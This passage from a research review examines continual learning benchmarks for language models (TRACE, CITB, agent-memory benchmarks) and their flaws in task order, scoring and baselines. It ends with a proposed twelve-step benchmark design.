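The score also depends on when each task arrives. Suppose accuracy on each of five tasks starts at 50 per cent, jumps to 80 as soon as training on that task begins and never falls. The five-task average is 56 during the first task, then 62, 68, 74 and 80. The mean of these is 68, so a learner that forgets nothing scores 68. Multitask training practises every task from the start and could score close to 80, so it isn't a fair upper bound for this score.

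The table gives the results for their main five-task sequence, averaged over five random seeds.

| Method | Area under the curve | Forgetting | Final accuracy (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 60.95 | 12.78 | 68.26 (3.87) |
| Replay | 62.81 | 4.35 | 76.21 (5.08) |
| A-GEM | 61.27 | 6.93 | 74.30 (2.59) |
| MbPA++ | 62.93 | 4.21 | 76.45 (5.11) |
| Multitask training | 74.34 | 3.95 | 77.72 (0.89) |
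| Separate models | – | – | 80.64 (1.37) |

Neither A-GEM nor MbPA++ was significantly better than replay on any measure. MbPA++ led replay by only 0.2 points, down from 12.8 in its original paper. That drop can't be attributed entirely to the new format, because Hussain and colleagues replayed old examples ten times as often as the original experiment did.

The significance tests also had low power. Replay's reduction in forgetting was significant, but its 8-point lead over unprotected training in final accuracy was not. With five seeds, this means the lead had a standard deviation of at least 6.4 points between seeds. The results give no reason to prefer the more complicated methods, but they don't show that the methods are equally good.

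Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that their format doesn't cover text generation or retrieval, and that their replay baseline's memory grows with the number of examples, which breaks their own rule that memory should be bounded.

### Harder tasks and side effects

TRACE (Wang et al., 2023) addresses two other faults of older benchmarks. Their datasets are too easy for large models, and their scores cover only the tasks in the sequence. TRACE has eight tasks, each with 5,000 training and 2,000 test examples. They are answering science questions, classifying the stance of central bank statements, summarizing council meetings, detecting stance in Chinese text, simplifying German news, completing Python code and solving two kinds of arithmetic problem.

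TRACE also measures how training on the eight tasks in sequence changes the model's general ability, instruction following and safety, which the tasks don't train directly. For general ability, it averages the change in score over six existing tests. For instruction following and safety, GPT-4 compares the trained model's answers with the original model's.

These are the results for Llama-2-13B-Chat. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, and BBH is a set of reasoning tasks.

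| Training | Average on the eight tasks | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (six examples in the prompt for the eight tasks) | 41.9 | 43.1 | 49.7 |
| All parameters, in sequence | 49.9 | 2.1 | 19.5 |
| One LoRA adapter, in sequence | 28.0 | 24.7 | 39.0 |
| Replay | 56.6 | 3.0 | 36.5 |

(The paper's abstract gives the starting GSM8K score as 28.8 instead of 43.1. The loss is very large either way.)

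Replay did very well on the eight tasks, with slightly positive backward transfer, but the model lost nearly all its ability to solve GSM8K problems. An ordinary continual learning benchmark would not have measured this loss. The LoRA adapter did badly on the eight tasks but kept more than half of the original GSM8K score.

The training answers for TRACE's arithmetic tasks are bare numbers, so the model may have learned to answer without working through the steps, which may explain part of the drop in its GSM8K score. When Wang and colleagues added written reasoning to the training data, the GSM8K score after training was 12.7 points higher than with ordinary sequential training.

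The average change in general ability can hide losses like this. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell by only 2.6 points after full fine-tuning, even though scores fell by 22.6 points on GSM8K and 10.1 on BBH. Gains of 9.8 points on multilingual questions and 7.3 on BoolQ offset about half of those losses, and the rest was averaged over six tests.

Instruction following got worse under all three training methods. GPT-4 rated most answers a tie with the original model's on safety, and Wang and colleagues concluded that training had left safety largely unaffected, but they based this on only 178 prompts about hateful speech. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned newer models on 3,000 harmless instructions and then tried to get harmful answers out of them. The success rate of these attacks rose from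 2.1 to 12.7 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2 to 9.8 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. The most damaging examples were often those with short answers, as in the classification tasks that make up most of the standard benchmarks.

TRACE also reproduces some of the older results about baselines. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.3 when trained with O-LoRA on 500 examples per task, and 39.5 with no training and six examples in the prompt. Separate models for each task scored 57.6 and multitask training scored 52.3, so multitask training was again not an upper bound.

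### What later studies did with TRACE

TRACE still separates methods on recent models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, a different team, ran it in three task orders on four models. Their own method, SVC, updates only selected directions within each weight matrix. These are the average scores for Llama3-8B after the last task:

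| Method | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, no protection | 39.2 | 29.8 | 20.1 |
| EWC | 33.0 | 34.3 | 36.9 |
| Replay | 38.6 | 41.9 | 39.6 |
| One LoRA adapter | 46.0 | 44.4 | 32.1 |
| O-LoRA | 39.7 | 41.4 | 43.4 |
| SVC | 49.6 | 50.5 | 49.2 |

EWC scores 6 points lower than no protection in the first task order and 17 points higher in the third. O-LoRA scores 6 points lower than a plain adapter in the first order and 11 points higher in the third. O-LoRA's reversal has little to do with forgetting. The plain adapter's backward transfer in the third order was only −2.8, implying an average of about 35 just after learning each task, compared with about 50 in the first order. The adapter seems to have failed to learn something in the third order, and a repeat run with another seed might give a quite different score.

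LoRA beats full fine-tuning on this model in all three orders, but in the 2023 paper it was far worse on four of the five models. That paper's advice to prefer full fine-tuning for the target tasks therefore doesn't hold in general.

The newest model in the study, Qwen3.5-9B, forgets less, but the side effects remain. After full fine-tuning, it scored 11.1, 49.6 and 4.3 on GSM8K across the three task orders, compared with 70 to 72 after SVC. Testing only the second order would have made the loss look much smaller.

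Many papers use fewer orders than this. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *SAE-FD* (2026) both describe TRACE as having one fixed order. Papers have also started to change the benchmark, as happened with the fifteen-dataset sequence. *SAE-FD* lists 500 test examples per task instead of 2,000. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) uses six of the eight tasks and scores them all by word overlap. For the German task, *Resolving Conflicts in Lifelong Learning via Aligning Updates in Subspaces* (2025) uses a measure designed for text simplification, while the 2026 study of SVC averages two measures of word overlap. Two papers that report an "average on TRACE" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

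### Learning from instructions

In *CITB*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023) studied continual learning in a model that already follows instructions. They drew their tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks with written definitions and worked examples. They first trained T5-small on 100 tasks, then on a sequence of either 19 dialogue tasks or 38 mixed ones. They tested it on the sequence, the original 100 tasks and 119 tasks that it never trained on. The scores measure word overlap with a reference answer.

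| Method | 19 dialogue tasks | 38 mixed tasks | 119 unseen tasks, after the 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sequence | 22.5 | 30.5 | 36.5 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 35.7 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| EWC | 34.5 | 38.6 | 34.0 |
| A-GEM, 10 examples per task | 33.2 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
| Replay, 10 examples per task | 38.4 | 43.1 | 30.1 |
| Multitask training | 42.1 | 44.9 | 33.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that plain sequential fine-tuning does about as well as existing continual learning methods. This is true on the dialogue tasks for every method except replay. On the longer sequence, EWC and A-GEM beat fine-tuning by about 4 points and replay beats it by 8. Replay also lowered performance on the unseen tasks the most, by 6 points, so it mainly protected the tasks in its memory.

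The most useful experiment changed only the prompt. When the prompt contained just a task code, such as "task565_circa_answer_generation", sequential fine-tuning on the 38 tasks averaged 13.9, with backward transfer of −30.3. When it contained a definition and two examples, the average was 34.8 and backward transfer was −2.8. With that fuller prompt, the five methods that started from the same model differed by only 1.2 points in backward transfer, so the content of the prompt mattered far more than the choice of method.

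A task code and a full definition both identify the task, so task identity alone can't explain the difference in forgetting. The code only helps if the model remembers what it stands for, whereas the definition describes the task in every prompt. A benchmark with full instructions is therefore closer to normal use, but it leaves much less forgetting to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CITB uses a very small model and only English tasks, and that scoring by word overlap suits some tasks poorly. They also found that results fluctuated a lot across their three task orders. The collection is large enough to address this by testing more sequences. *Training Prompt Matters* covers 120 different sequences in one analysis with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

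### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Many recent benchmarks test whether an agent (a model that takes actions with tools) gets better at a job through experience, usually by keeping notes or past conversations. They no longer test changes to the model's weights. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several, including LifelongAgentBench, AgentCL and SWE-Bench-CL, which arranges software problems from the same project in sequence.

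Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal most directly with prior knowledge. In one of their six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names. It can learn the naming scheme from early questions and use it later, but it can't have learned it in pretraining. Halfway through, the names change. Asawa and colleagues run the same system with and without its memory and score the difference as a share of the possible improvement:

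gain = (reward with memory − reward without memory) / (maximum reward − reward without memory)

If a system scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 25 per cent of the possible improvement. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt, gained 25.4 per cent. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

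Asawa and colleagues say that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. Their evidence for GPT-5.4 is mixed. The model gained 20.1 per cent with the full history and 20.2 per cent with the memory system Mem0, though two other memory systems did much worse. The researchers didn't test any method that updates weights, so the benchmark results don't yet show whether O-LoRA or replay would help.

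*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Passing a level can reflect general skill as well as learning. Measuring the learning would require a comparison, like Asawa and colleagues', with the same system starting each level afresh.

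Benchmarks that train the weights still have faults found in earlier ones. *MLLM-CTBench* (2025), which tests models that handle images and text, uses two task orders and finds that interference depends on the order. *ReCoLoRA* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B on six GLUE tasks in a single order. It picks the most probable of each task's permitted answers, which prevents wrong label words but reveals which labels apply. Chen and colleagues also note that no dedicated benchmark tests whether a model keeps its values as it learns when norms conflict.

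Test-data contamination is probably getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a sharp rise in contamination that now reaches base models, before any instruction training. Its test lets a model keep writing after it has answered a question and checks whether it produces other questions from the same test set. The benchmarks it examines include TriviaQA, which is part of the 2019 question-answering sequence, and HumanEval, a coding test that the SVC study uses to check for side effects.

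### A specification

Asawa and colleagues argue that chaining existing datasets can't isolate learning from experience, because a strong enough model could do well without such learning. Researchers can still use a chain to compare methods that update weights if they first measure what the model already knows. The following design uses eight tasks and is small enough for a university group to run.

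1. **Use one dataset per skill.** Seven could be Amazon, Yahoo Answers, MNLI, BoolQ, QQP, WiC and FewRel. In the fifteen-dataset benchmark, three skills make up two-thirds of the average.
2. **Make the eighth task from invented facts.** T5 had already trained on nine of the fifteen datasets, and no model can have seen facts about people who don't exist.
3. **Record accuracy before training, and run the leakage test.** Replace any dataset where separate training adds less than 10 points. The best untrained models are within about 4 points of the record on AG News and 1 on DBpedia.
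4. **Use 3,000 training and 2,000 test examples per task, and publish the files.** If the official test set is too small, hold out training examples. CB has 56 test items, and papers on "the standard benchmark" differ about 55-fold in training data.
5. **Run eight orders.** With eight tasks, eight orders are enough to put every task in every position once and directly after every other task once. On TRACE, EWC went from 6 points behind unprotected training to 17 ahead when only the order changed.
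6. **Test with two prompts.** One should give a full instruction in wording that the model hasn't trained on, and the other only a task code. In CITB, this choice changed backward transfer by 27 points.
7. **Score answers in two ways.** Report exact match and the best of the permitted answers, and average accuracy over classes so that always answering "yes" on BoolQ scores 50. O-LoRA's single-adapter baseline scored 1.6 per cent, far below guessing, and exact match alone can't explain why.
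8. **Retrain only the output layer at the end, for every method.** Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, found that this closed 96 to 99 per cent of the gap to joint training for replay and distillation methods, and about three quarters for plain fine-tuning. The retraining uses old data, so the result shows what is recoverable, not how well the method works in use.
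9. **Choose settings on other datasets.** AG News, IMDB and RTE would do, with the same number of candidate settings and the same total computation for each method. O-LoRA's published settings for the fifteen datasets include 90 separate penalty strengths.
10. **Rerun every baseline.** These should include replay with a small memory, a frozen model with new output layers, and examples in the prompt. For the upper reference, take the better of separate and multitask training on each dataset. O-LoRA's table includes baseline scores from experiments with far less data.
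11. **Check abilities outside the sequence, and report each one separately.** Arithmetic, unseen instructions and resistance to harmful requests are a reasonable minimum. TRACE's average of −2.6 hid a 22.6-point loss in arithmetic.
12. **Publish the accuracy matrix for every order, and compare methods order by order.** Give an interval for the difference, and repeat at least two of the orders with new seeds. O-LoRA's lead over LFPT5 on fifteen datasets was 0.3 points, with an interval of about −8 to 8.

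Training five sequential methods in eight task orders would take 320 runs, each on a single task, for a total of 960,000 examples per pass over the data. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used 2.3 million examples to train one method in four orders. Current models are much larger than BERT, so each example takes more computation, but the whole comparison would still be practical with a model of about a billion parameters.
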